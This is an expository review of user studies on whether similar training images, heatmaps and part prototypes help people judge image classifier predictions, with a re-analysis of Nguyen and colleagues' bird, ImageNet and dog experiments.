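# Do similar training examples help people judge an image classifier? Evidence from user studies

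## What users are shown and how their judgement is measured

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or types of skin lesion. Developers build one by collecting many photographs with known labels, called a training set, and adjusting a neural network until its outputs agree with those labels. The network may be very accurate, but it outputs only a label, and a user who doubts that label can inspect only the network's millions of numerical parameters. Researchers in explainable AI have proposed many ways to explain predictions. Two common ones for images are to overlay a heatmap, which colours the pixels said to matter for the prediction, and to show training images that resemble the input. To test whether such explanations help, researchers show people a mixture of right and wrong predictions, with or without an explanation,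 and record how well they judge them.

Suppose a birdwatcher photographs a song sparrow and a classifier labels the picture "Lincoln's sparrow", a similar-looking species, with 62% confidence. The birdwatcher knows neither species well and must decide whether to believe the label.

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, used a typical image classifier, a standard ResNet-50 network trained on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network's layers turn a photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers, called features, which give its position in what researchers call feature space. A final layer turns the features into 200 scores, one per species, and a standard formula rescales the scores into fractions that add up to one. The species with the largest fraction is the prediction, and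 that fraction is the confidence score. A confidence score of 62% does not necessarily mean the prediction has a 62% chance of being right; researchers would have to check that on test photographs. This network was right on 85.83% of the photographs kept out of training.

### Retrieving similar images

A nearest-neighbour explanation reuses these features. The researchers run every training photograph through the network once and store the result, then do the same with the birdwatcher's photograph. They decide which training images may compete, either all of them or only those that carry the predicted label. They measure the distance from the input to each candidate and display the k closest, often three or five. If f(x) is the feature list of the input and f(z) that of a training image, each with m numbers, the Euclidean distance is

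d(x, z) = √[ (f₁(x) − f₁(z))² + … + (fₘ(x) − fₘ(z))² ]

and the cosine distance is

d(x, z) = 1 − f(x)·f(z) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(z)‖),

where the dot stands for multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up, and ‖ ‖ for the length of a list. Cosine distance ignores length and compares direction only. The two can disagree. Take an input with just two features, (3, 4), and two training images at (6, 8) and (4, 3). By Euclidean distance the second is much closer (1.4 against 5). By cosine distance the first is closer, since it lies in exactly the same direction as the input.

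The choice of candidates matters more to the user. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed users the three nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance, taken only from the predicted class. In the sparrow example, all three pictures would show real Lincoln's sparrows, chosen because they look most like the misidentified bird. This makes the difference the birdwatcher has to notice as small as possible. A search across all classes might have found a few song sparrows, which would at least have hinted at another possible label.

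Examples can also be chosen for how typical they are of a class rather than how close they are to the input. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, used handwritten digits in the Kannada script, which was unfamiliar to their participants. Their method computes a median image for each class and picks the three training images of the predicted class that differ least from it in the regions most important for that class. The selected images were further from the input than ordinary neighbours were (6.87 against 4.92 on average) and nearer to the median image (4.14 against 5.55). The ranking formula does not include the input, so the selected images are more like typical class members than neighbours in the usual sense.

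Participants usually see more than the explanation. In the 2021 study by Nguyen and colleagues, everyone first read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three random training images of it, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. Because even the group "without explanation" saw these images, the experiment measures the added benefit of similar examples for people who have already seen random ones.

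### Heatmaps and part prototypes

GradCAM, a widely used heatmap method, uses the coarse grids produced by a network's last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the photograph one learned pattern occurs. It computes how strongly the predicted class's score depends on each grid, adds the grids together with those strengths as weights, and stretches the sum over the photograph as colour. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small share of pixels, say 5%, that keeps the class score as high as possible. The 2021 study tested both methods, along with a control overlay from a separate program that marks whatever object stands out in the picture, without reference to the classifier. If users do equally well with the control, the benefit of a real heatmap is unlikely to come from what it reveals about the classifier.

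A heatmap on the sparrow might highlight the streaked breast, showing where the evidence lay but not why those streaks counted towards Lincoln's sparrow. Part prototypes address this second point. A part prototype is a patch of a training image that a classifier has learned to match against parts of new images. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a framework for testing visual explanations on people, describes two such classifiers. ProtoPNet, trained on the bird photographs, has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species. It finds the region of the input most similar to each prototype, scores the similarity, and predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of scores. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, it treats the part as present if the similarity exceeds a threshold and absent otherwise, then moves to the next node until it reaches a species.

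These explanations contain a lot of information. A ProtoPNet prediction comes with ten prototypes, each with a source image, a heatmap, a score and a weight, and the ProtoTree for birds has 511 decision nodes. Kim and colleagues simplified both after pilot tests, and their participants made only the last two decisions in the tree. Results from such a study apply to the simplified display, which is probably as much as a lay user would tolerate.

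### Explanations added afterwards and explanations built in

ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compute their predictions from the matches they display, which researchers call being interpretable by design. GradCAM is called post-hoc because its heatmap is added to a network that would have made the same prediction without it. Similar images can be either kind of explanation, and the screen may look the same in both cases.

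The three Lincoln's sparrows in the earlier example are a post-hoc explanation, because the network's last layer had already chosen the label before the search for neighbours began. The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues also included a classifier that uses neighbours to choose the label. It ranks the training photographs of all species by cosine distance, takes the nearest 20, and predicts the most common species among them. Its confidence score is that species' share of the 20. This classifier was right on 85.46% of the test birds, which made it almost as accurate as the ordinary network.

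Here the neighbouring images do produce the label, but users saw at most five of them, all from the winning species. If the sparrow got nine votes for Lincoln's sparrow, seven for song sparrow and four for other birds, the birdwatcher would see five Lincoln's sparrows and a confidence of 45%. The birdwatcher would not see the seven song sparrows, which are arguably the most useful part of the evidence.

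### Similarity and influence on training

It is tempting to read the neighbours of a post-hoc explanation as the images that taught the network its answer. That is a separate claim, and it has a definite meaning. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, give the usual definition, in which one removes a set S of training images, trains again by the same procedure, and compares:

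influence of S on x = (loss at x after training without S) − (loss at x after training on everything).

The loss is a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. Feature distance measures only how far apart the finished network places two pictures, so a photograph of a Lincoln's sparrow taken after training could be the nearest to the birdwatcher's picture even though it had no influence on training.

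Retraining once for every image is normally out of the question, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, so researchers approximate. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, asked how the loss on x would change if one training image z counted very slightly more:

I(z, x) = −∇L(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The term ∇L(z) describes how the network's loss on z responds to small changes in its parameters, and ∇L(x) does the same for the input x. H, the second derivatives of the average training loss, accounts for how much changing the parameters would raise the loss on the other training images. A negative value means that z helped reduce the loss on x. The formula doesn't require z to resemble x. When Koh and Liang applied it to a network that told dogs from fish, some of the training images that helped most with one photograph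 of a fish were dogs, and the network represented these dogs very differently from the fish. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) reports that in an ordinary network, the most influential training image had the same label as the test image only 55.1% of the time.

How far similarity and influence come apart in practice is disputed. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that trains a great many networks on random parts of the training set and fits a formula that predicts the output from the images present. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this formula picked out 40 images per test picture whose removal sufficed to overturn 20% of the predictions. The best of the alternatives, which included distance in feature space, needed more than 600. But Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on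 Images*, got much better results from plain similarity. They took features from a network trained without labels and ranked only images of the test picture's own class. Removing up to 1,280 images chosen in this way overturned 55% of predictions, against 31% for a datamodel built from 10,000 trained networks. (A datamodel built from 300,000 still did better.)

So similar images often do matter, but features from ordinary supervised training, which the 2021 study used to find its neighbours, did worse in the same tests. Results also depend on the kind of test. Tailor and colleagues planted mislabelled images with a small pattern in one corner, and feature similarity recovered 98.5% of the planted images behind an error, while an approximation of influence functions found 5.8%. A shared conspicuous mark is an easy case for similarity. When they removed images and retrained, feature similarity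 did worse than their own methods on both image collections.

A user cannot tell by looking whether a training image influenced the classifier's output. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which deals with image generators, shows that methods based on visual similarity alone rank plausible images at the top but do poorly when those images are removed and the model is retrained. This matters a great deal to a developer who wants to know which training images to repair, though it may matter little to the birdwatcher, who can use a good comparison picture whether or not it influenced the model.

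### The judgements

Most studies of similar images use an accept-or-reject task, in which the user sees one prediction and says whether it is correct. In the 2021 study, each participant saw a single type of explanation, practised on five images, and then answered 40 yes-or-no questions, ten of which served only to screen out careless participants. Kim and colleagues instead asked people to rate their confidence in the prediction. They worried that seeing only one explanation encourages people to agree with it, so their main test was a four-way choice task, in which users see explanations for four candidate classes and pick the correct one. They also hid the class names, because a person who knows song sparrows could otherwise reject "Lincoln's sparrow" without looking at the explanation. Guessing gives an expected score of 25% in the four-way task and 50% in an accept-or-reject task, so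 raw scores from the two tasks can't be compared directly.

Simulatability is how well a user can predict the classifier's output, whether or not that output is correct. For the sparrow, the right answer is the classifier's mistaken label, "Lincoln's sparrow", so an expert who names the true species fails. Some researchers let people choose the output from several options while they can see the explanations. Others first train people on examples with explanations, then test them on new photographs without explanations, which is a stricter test of whether they have learned how the classifier behaves.

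Ratings are easier to collect but harder to interpret. Ford and Keane asked participants how helpful each explanation was and gave them a questionnaire about trust and satisfaction, but scored the accuracy of their judgements separately. The separation is necessary because more trust is not always better. The goal is trust calibration, meaning that users trust the classifier more when it is correct than when it is wrong.

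In the last kind of task, the user judges the classifier as a whole. Suppose that most Lincoln's sparrows in the training set stood on wet grass, and that the network labels almost any sparrow on wet grass as a Lincoln's sparrow. A user who looks at the grass might notice this from a series of predictions whose neighbours all stand on wet grass, but not from the birdwatcher's single photograph.

### Accuracy and the error share

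In an accept-or-reject task, accuracy depends on how people treat right and wrong predictions and also on how many of each they meet. Let e be the error share, the fraction of predictions that are wrong. Then

A = (1 − e) × (share of right predictions accepted) + e × (share of wrong predictions rejected).

Rejecting a right prediction is under-reliance, and accepting a wrong one is over-reliance. Experimenters usually raise the share of wrong predictions, e, on purpose, because a study with few errors would show little about how people handle them. The 2022 study drew 300 right and 300 wrong predictions for each classifier, so e was 0.5, although the bird network is wrong on only about 14% of test photographs. In the 2021 study, the network misclassified two-thirds of the image pool, and half of those errors were on photographs with tiny alterations designed to fool it.

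The error share e can determine whether users' checking improves accuracy. If users accept 90% of right predictions and reject 50% of wrong ones, they score 70% in the laboratory, where e is 0.5, compared with 50% if they accepted everything. In use, where e is 0.14, the same behaviour scores 84%, compared with 86% for accepting everything. At that error share, checking improves accuracy only if users reject wrong predictions at more than six times the rate they reject right ones. Complementary performance is a stricter standard, because person and classifier together must beat both the classifier alone and the person alone.

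Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by sorting the unaltered photographs into six groups by difficulty and correctness, and weighting the accuracy in each group by that group's frequency in the original collection. One group, correct predictions with high confidence, made up 70.93% of their dog photographs. The correction is sensible, but it assumes people would behave the same way if errors were rare. They may well not, since somebody who has seen thirty correct labels in a row is likely to check the next one less carefully.

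### Sensitivity and bias

Two users can reach the same accuracy in opposite ways, and signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with the detection of faint signals, separates them. Sensitivity is the ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones. Bias is a general readiness to accept or reject, whatever the prediction. Let H be the share of right predictions that a user accepts and F the share of wrong ones. The formulas are

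d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) for sensitivity, and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)] for bias,

where Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A negative c means that the user accepts readily. Here are three invented users:

| User | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if 50% of labels are wrong | Accuracy if 14% are wrong |
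|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% | 79% |
| Neutral | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Wary | 50% | 16% | 1.0 | +0.5 | 67% | 55% |

All three users are equally good at telling a right label from a wrong one. Suppose the neutral user is shown three pictures of Lincoln's sparrows with every "Lincoln's sparrow" label, and becomes as willing to agree as the trusting user. Under-reliance falls from 31% to 16%, so a study that tested only right predictions would report a success. But over-reliance rises from 31% to 50%, because the pictures have made the user more willing to agree without improving their ability to tell right labels from wrong ones. This is still a gain where errors are rare, so bias in the technical sense is not always a fault.

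Benk and Miller (2026) found such shifts in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, in which 290 people judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, some with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. Compared with no AI, the threshold c, here for judging that a theme was present, was 0.19 lower with a recommendation alone and 0.34 lower with a recommendation and an explanation.

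People can also err towards refusal. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions and looked at cases where a person's own answer differed from the AI's. People took over the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and in 20% of those where it was wrong, which works out at a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6. Because these people had an answer of their own, unlike the birdwatcher, the accuracy formula needs a further term p for how often that answer is right:

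A = p(1 − e) + p × e × (1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − e) × H

The first part covers cases where both are right, and H and F now apply only to disagreements. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis for 16 conditions in which the AI also explained its answer, and found no clear overall pattern of higher sensitivity or greater readiness to accept. Only one of the 16 conditions involved images, and it came from a study of dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer.

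## Similar examples compared with heatmaps

Nguyen and colleagues designed their 2021 study mainly to test heatmaps. Hundreds of papers had proposed or used heatmap methods, but researchers had mostly scored these methods automatically, for instance by checking whether the strongest colour fell on the labelled object. The study found that those scores correlated only weakly with how well people judged predictions. One group of participants saw nearest neighbours instead of a heatmap, so the study also compared the two directly.

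### The 2021 experiment

The classifier was ResNet-34, a smaller relative of the network that labelled birds in the 2022 study. It correctly labelled 73.31% of test photographs from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, from animals to household objects. Current classifiers do much better, so the study is now mainly useful for what it shows about people. The researchers ran the experiment once with photographs from all of ImageNet and once with Stanford Dogs, the part of ImageNet that covers 120 breeds. They expected dogs to be harder, and participants' reports support this, since they said they knew the class in 79% of the ImageNet questions but only 43% of the dog questions.

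The participants were 320 lay people from an online recruitment site, 161 for ImageNet and 159 for dogs. These totals exclude anyone who got any of the ten easy screening questions wrong on ImageNet, or more than two wrong on dogs. For each of 30 scored questions, participants saw a photograph, the predicted label and the confidence score, then accepted or rejected the label. Each experiment had five groups of 30 to 35 people, which differed in what else they saw. One group saw nothing more, another saw three nearest neighbours from the predicted class, and the other three each saw one type of heatmap, from GradCAM, Extremal Perturbation or the control program that ignores the classifier.

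Each experiment drew on 450 photographs. The classifier had labelled 150 correctly and 150 wrongly, and the other 150 were adversarial, meaning altered to fool it. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the 300 unaltered photographs by how well the classifier's confidence matched whether it was right. On easy photographs, it was right with at least 80% confidence or wrong with less than 30%. On hard ones, it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. On medium ones, its confidence was between 40% and 60%. Each level had 50 right and 50 wrong predictions.

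Because of this balancing, a high confidence score among the unaltered photographs went with a wrong label exactly as often as with a right one, so the score was useless as a guide. In the real collection of dog photographs it is a very good guide, since roughly 94% of the labels with at least 80% confidence are right. The score was the only aid that every group had, so making it useless in the experiment probably left more room for explanations to help than there would be in practice.

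### Accuracy on everyday objects and on dogs

The table gives the average accuracy of each group, first on all photographs and then on the unaltered ones.

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, unaltered | Dogs, all | Dogs, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.44% | 73.17% | 61.71% | 58.33% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 73.88% | 60.56% | 58.47% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 73.39% | 56.67% | 55.72% |
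| Control heatmap | 72.06% | 72.25% | 61.67% | 58.91% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 76.59% | 57.20% | 56.73% |

On ImageNet, users shown neighbours did best, and the heatmaps made almost no difference. Nguyen and colleagues compared the groups with a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks individual participants' scores. Users shown neighbours scored significantly higher than those shown GradCAM or the control heatmap (p < 0.035), and the three heatmap groups did not differ significantly from one another.

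They did not report a test of neighbours against the confidence score alone, the comparison that matters most to a developer deciding whether to add pictures. Judging roughly from the published averages and spreads, that gap of 3.6 points is about two standard errors, right at the usual threshold for significance. The gap between neighbours and GradCAM is about the same, but the gap between neighbours and Extremal Perturbation is about 1.4 standard errors. So neighbours probably helped on ImageNet, but the evidence that they beat every heatmap is weak.

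The order changed on dogs, where users with neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than users with the control heatmap or the confidence score alone (p < 0.024). No other pair differed significantly. By the same rough calculation, neighbours fell short of the confidence score alone by about 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence that neighbours hurt performance on dogs is no stronger than the evidence that they helped on ImageNet. All five groups did badly on dogs. Two-thirds of the labels in the pool were wrong, so a participant who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

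### Better judgement or more agreement

Nguyen and colleagues also published each group's accuracy on the unaltered photographs separately for right and wrong predictions. These figures pool everyone in a group, so they give only approximate values for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c, where a more negative number means people accepted predictions more readily).

| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | d′ | c | Dogs: right / wrong labels accepted | d′ | c |
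|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 86% / 39% | 1.34 | −0.39 | 75% / 58% | 0.47 | −0.44 |
| GradCAM | 89% / 41% | 1.47 | −0.50 | 78% / 61% | 0.50 | −0.52 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% / 40% | 1.37 | −0.42 | 79% / 68% | 0.35 | −0.63 |
| Control heatmap | 84% / 40% | 1.25 | −0.36 | 71% / 54% | 0.46 | −0.33 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 89% / 37% | 1.58 | −0.45 | 80% / 67% | 0.39 | −0.63 |

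On ImageNet, users shown neighbours accepted more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones, so their judgement improved. On dogs, they accepted more of both. Their sensitivity was, if anything, slightly lower than with the confidence score alone, and the main change was that they agreed with the classifier more often. They accepted 73.4% of all labels on unaltered dog photographs, compared with 66.7% in the group that saw only the confidence score. Nguyen and colleagues noted this and pointed out that people had reacted to explanations in the same way in earlier studies of text.

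The researchers' examples suggest why. In one ImageNet photograph, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, with 20% confidence. The three neighbours were real lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked, so a participant who knew neither species could see that something was wrong. On easy photographs with wrong labels, users with neighbours were right 88.6% of the time, against 78.6% with confidence alone and 77.6% with GradCAM. (Extremal Perturbation came close, at 86.4%.)

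Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels in which the classifier had little confidence. For a partly hidden pack of African hunting dogs, the retrieved images showed the species close up, and participants could match what was visible. On these correct, low-confidence labels, users with neighbours were right 83.9% of the time, compared with 75.5% for users who saw only the classifier's confidence. A GradCAM heatmap would usually just have highlighted the animals, and it would have looked much the same if the label had been wrong.

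Users shown neighbours were the least accurate of the five groups on ImageNet photographs that the classifier had got wrong with medium confidence. Their accuracy was 55.0%, against 59.2% for users shown only the classifier's confidence, although many of the photographs they misjudged had debatable ground-truth labels.

With dogs, the kind of comparison that exposed the bee-eater often doesn't reveal the error. A classifier tends to confuse breeds that look alike, such as a mountain dog and a Gordon setter, so the lay user finds three good matches and accepts the wrong label. The birdwatcher had the same problem with the Lincoln's sparrow. This suggests that neighbours from the predicted class help when the classifier confuses classes that the user can tell apart.

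### Taking out the adversarial photographs

Users with neighbours did worse on dogs than users with confidence alone, largely because of the adversarial photographs. On unaltered dogs they were only 1.6 points behind, and all the groups scored within about three points of each other. If a third of the answers concerned adversarial photographs, the published averages imply that users with confidence alone correctly rejected about 68% of the false labels on adversarial dogs, and users with neighbours about 58%. The same arithmetic reproduces the 75.07% that Nguyen and colleagues give for neighbours on adversarial ImageNet photographs, so these estimates should be close. This ten-point gap, on a third of the questions, accounts for about three-quarters of the overall deficit.

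On ImageNet, by contrast, users who saw neighbours also did about four points better on the adversarial photographs than users who saw only the classifier's confidence. An attack usually produced a label that looked wrong next to real examples of that class.

Whether to count the deliberately manipulated photographs depends on the use. Someone who checks images for a security service may well encounter them, but a birdwatcher or dog owner will not. For ordinary use, the experiment shows little difference between any of the displays on dog images, as long as right and wrong labels are equally common.

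### Reweighting by real frequencies

When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the six sets by their shares of the real collection, neighbours rose from nearly last to first on dogs, with 82.88%.

The table below shows how that happened. The paper gives the first weight and the total for each level of difficulty. The other weights and the last column are estimates from its remaining tables, and they agree with the reweighted accuracies the paper reports.

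| Dogs, unaltered | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Medium, right | Medium, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real photographs | 70.9% | 3.2% | 10.3% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 4.4% | |
| Nothing more | 86.7% | 67.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% | 64.4% | 25.9% | 76% |
| GradCAM | 90.3% | 63.1% | 84.0% | 34.6% | 59.4% | 19.6% | 80% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87.6% | 58.9% | 79.8% | 22.2% | 70.6% | 15.2% | 76% |
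| Control heatmap | 84.0% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 59.4% | 28.0% | 75% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 97.5% | 56.0% | 76.9% | 24.6% | 60.4% | 18.8% | 83% |

For neighbours the sum is

0.709 × 97.5 + 0.032 × 56.0 + 0.103 × 76.9 + 0.099 × 24.6 + 0.013 × 60.4 + 0.044 × 18.8 ≈ 82.9.

The first set determines the overall result. Users with neighbours accepted 97.5% of the right labels that the classifier had given with high confidence, and users with confidence alone accepted 86.7%. The difference of 10.8 points, multiplied by 0.709, adds 7.7 points to the total. In all three sets of wrong labels, users with neighbours did worse than users with confidence alone, so neighbours do not help people catch errors. The reversal is real, but users with neighbours did better on dogs because neighbours reduce under-reliance where almost every label is right.

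Nguyen and colleagues also compared the 82.88% with the classifier working alone, at 81.14%, and concluded that people shown neighbours had outperformed it. The classifier's figure comes from a rule that accepts a label if the confidence is at least 50% and otherwise rejects it. If the comparison held, it would be a case of complementary performance on a hard task.

It does not hold, because the two figures cover different photographs. The 81.14% comes from the full collection of dogs. The 82.88% comes from the six sets, and these leave out every photograph with a confidence between 30% and 40% or between 60% and 80%, which is about a fifth of the collection. The researchers argued that the gap was too small to matter. But the six sets are much kinder to the rule than the full collection is. By definition, the rule is right about every easy photograph and wrong about every hard one, and it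 gets slightly more than half of the medium ones right. Easy photographs make up 74.1% of the real total for the six sets and medium ones 20.2%, so on these photographs the rule would score

0.741 × 100 + 0.202 × 54 ≈ 85%.

That is about two points better than people who saw neighbours. A user who accepted every label would score about 82.5% on the same photographs. So on dogs, lay people who looked at three similar images did about as well as if they had accepted every label, and they would have done better using a fixed threshold on the confidence score.

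The same correction also changes the ImageNet results. After reweighting, users with confidence alone scored 84.79% and users with GradCAM scored 88.77%. According to the published tables, users with neighbours or Extremal Perturbation scored about 88%, and users with the control heatmap about 87%. Neighbours lose their lead because the photographs on which they helped most, those labelled with low confidence, whether rightly or wrongly, make up only about a tenth of the real collection. All four displays still give a modest benefit over confidence alone, including the control heatmap, which ignores the classifier.

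Nguyen and colleagues report that people who saw heatmaps beat the classifier alone by 6 to 8 points, but their baseline was the rule's 80.79% on the full collection. The rule would score about 85% on the photographs in the six sets, so the gain is closer to 2 to 4 points. People who saw only the confidence score did no better than the rule. The heatmap result is still complementary performance in a limited sense, since people and the classifier together beat the classifier alone, but nobody measured how well the participants would have judged the photographs without the classifier.

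### Similar images compared with random ones

Every group first saw three random training images of the predicted class. The group with neighbours then saw three more images of that class, for a total of six, while the other groups saw only the first three. No group saw three additional random images, so the benefit on ImageNet might come from the similarity of the extra images or just from seeing more images.

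The design could also understate the benefit of showing examples. Someone who has never seen a lorikeet learns most from the first picture of one, and participants in every group had already seen such a picture. A developer whose screen shows only a label and a score might gain more from adding neighbours than the 3.6 points in the study, and might gain nearly as much from adding random examples.

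Participants' reports of which ImageNet classes they knew give a partial check on whether neighbours mainly serve to teach unfamiliar classes. On classes they didn't know, users with neighbours were right 74.3% of the time, compared with 69.9% for users with confidence alone. On classes they did know, the figures were 76.5% and 73.1%. The benefit was only slightly larger on unfamiliar classes, which does not suggest that teaching is the neighbours' main role. The comparison is loose, though, because each group gave fewer than 200 answers on the unknown classes.

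### Machine-learning experts

Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision. The six who saw neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw GradCAM averaged 68.00%. The gap was larger on unaltered photographs (78.45% against 67.31%) than on adversarial ones (73.44% against 69.57%).

The sample is too small to support the researchers' claim that neighbours were far more effective for experts. Each person answered 30 questions, so the difference comes to about 13 answers in every 150. Scores also varied more between people with GradCAM, with a standard deviation of 8.69 points against 2.98 with neighbours, and among five people one weak performer can pull the average down by several points. The groups also differed in expertise, because the researchers recruited people very familiar with heatmap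 methods for GradCAM and people very familiar with nearest-neighbour methods for neighbours. No expert group saw the confidence score alone.

Experts with neighbours did almost exactly as well as lay users with neighbours (76.08%), and experts with GradCAM did worse than lay users with GradCAM (72.58%). Knowing how a heatmap works apparently didn't help them judge whether a picture shows a lorikeet, for example. Experts in the subject of the photographs, such as dog breeders, might have had an advantage.

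### Other comparisons of examples and heatmaps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images, from 52 publications. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% found some benefit, 30% some harm and 70% some null result. The shares total more than 100% because a study could report different outcomes for different conditions. GradCAM's weak result in the 2021 experiment was therefore quite typical.

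Heatmaps did even worse against alternatives. Plain heatmaps came out worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with an improved heatmap or another type of explanation. Müller warns against reading too much into this, since researchers often design such studies to show off a new method. The review also had no quality threshold, and only 53% of its 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance. Its counts show how often a result occurred but not how large the effects were.

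Seven publications in the review compared heatmaps with examples or related explanations, and in most of them heatmaps did worse. This is weaker support for nearest neighbours than it seems, because the seven include the 2021 study and some of the others tested part prototypes or explanations built from learned concepts. The tasks also differed, with some requiring participants to predict the classifier's output instead of checking it.

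Müller's review includes some exceptions. It reports that Cau and colleagues (2023) found heatmaps more helpful than examples when the classifier was wrong but confident. Yang and colleagues (2021) asked people to predict the classifier's output. Heatmaps worked better when the classifier was wrong about a familiar image, and examples worked better when it was right about an unfamiliar one. The finding for unfamiliar images fits the results with dogs, where neighbours mainly helped people accept correct labels for breeds that many of them did not know.

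Müller explains the overall pattern by noting that a heatmap conveys only location. Location is useful when it is the missing information, as when someone is learning which spot on a leaf separates two species. It is much less useful when someone is deciding whether a bird in plain view is a lorikeet, because they already know where the bird is. A similar image at least gives them something to compare the bird with.

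The largest direct comparison used mushroom picking, a task in which mistakes can be fatal. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024) had 501 people pick mushrooms in a game, helped by a classifier they could trust or overrule. Separate groups saw GradCAM heatmaps, nearest neighbours or "network dissection" concepts, which are human names for the patterns that parts of the network respond to. Nearest neighbours improved people's decisions the most, and GradCAM helped less than its popularity would suggest.

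This result is evidence against concluding from the dog experiment that similar images fail whenever the classes look alike and the user is a novice. Most people know as little about mushrooms as about dog breeds, and many poisonous species resemble edible ones. But the effects in the mushroom study varied from one item to the next. Explanations seemed to work best when they revealed a reason to doubt a wrong classification or to trust a right one, as the lorikeets did for the bee-eater. If so, the average benefit in any study depends heavily on which photographs the researchers choose, and a different set of mushrooms could have changed which type of explanation helped most.

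More recent work has tended to assume that examples have an advantage. *Comparables XAI* (2026), which proposes a new way of explaining predictions by comparing cases, cites three earlier studies in which examples did better than other formats such as attributions, and credits this to how intuitive examples are. It did not compare examples with heatmaps on images. Ford and Keane (2025) also left out heatmaps and compared two ways of choosing examples. With their more typical examples of the predicted class, people judged the Kannada digits faster than with ordinary nearest neighbours (12.9 seconds against 15.7 on average) and were better at recognising the classifier's mistakes. The choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the choice between examples and heatmaps, and the 2021 experiment used ordinary nearest neighbours.

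## Examples combined with highlighted regions

A similar training image doesn't show which of its features the network matched. When the birdwatcher compares the song sparrow with three Lincoln's sparrows, the network may have matched the streaks on the breast, the posture or the wet grass, and the birdwatcher can't tell which from the pictures. A heatmap marks a region of the input but doesn't show what that region resembles. Several groups of researchers have therefore combined the two by drawing boxes around matching parts of the input and the training image. The birdwatcher can then check whether the streaks really are alike if the boxes mark the birds' breasts, and has a reason to doubt the label if they mark the grass.

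### From whole images to matched patches

The 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues built two classifiers of this kind, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, on top of the nearest-neighbour classifier described earlier. Both start by ranking the training photographs by cosine distance and keeping the nearest 50. EMD-Corr then compares the input with each of the 50 candidates as follows:

1. It divides both images into a 7 × 7 grid, which gives 49 patches per image, and takes 2,048 features for each patch.
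2. It gives each patch a weight, which is larger if the patch resembles the other image as a whole.
3. It computes the cosine distance d between every patch of the input and every patch of the candidate, 2,401 pairs in all.
4. It looks for the cheapest way to move the weights of the input's patches onto the candidate's patches, as if they were heaps of earth. If f is the amount moved between two patches, the cost of the move is d × f. Mathematicians call the lowest total cost the Earth Mover's Distance, hence "EMD".
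5. It keeps the five pairs with the largest f and adds up d × f for those five only. This sum is the new distance between the two images.

The classifier sorts the 50 candidates by this new distance, and the 20 nearest vote on the label. Users see up to five images from the winning class, with boxes marking the five matched patches in each.

CHM-Corr works in the opposite order. A separate network, trained to find corresponding points in two pictures, first pairs each of the input's 49 patches with a patch in the candidate. CHM-Corr then discards the input patches that have little similarity to the candidate as a whole, measures the cosine similarity of the remaining pairs, and adds up the five highest values. The vote among 20 candidates is the same.

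Comparing patches can correct errors caused by a misleading background. The plain nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares whole images, labelled an ibex against a cloudy sky as a parachute because pictures of parachutes also contain a lot of cloudy sky. CHM-Corr matched mostly parts of the animal and labelled it correctly. On average, though, the new classifiers were no more accurate on ordinary photographs. On the test birds, EMD-Corr was right 84.98% of the time and CHM-Corr 83.27%, against 85.46% for plain neighbours. They were also slower. Their re-ranking took about two and seven seconds per bird photograph, respectively, while the plain search took a small fraction of a second.

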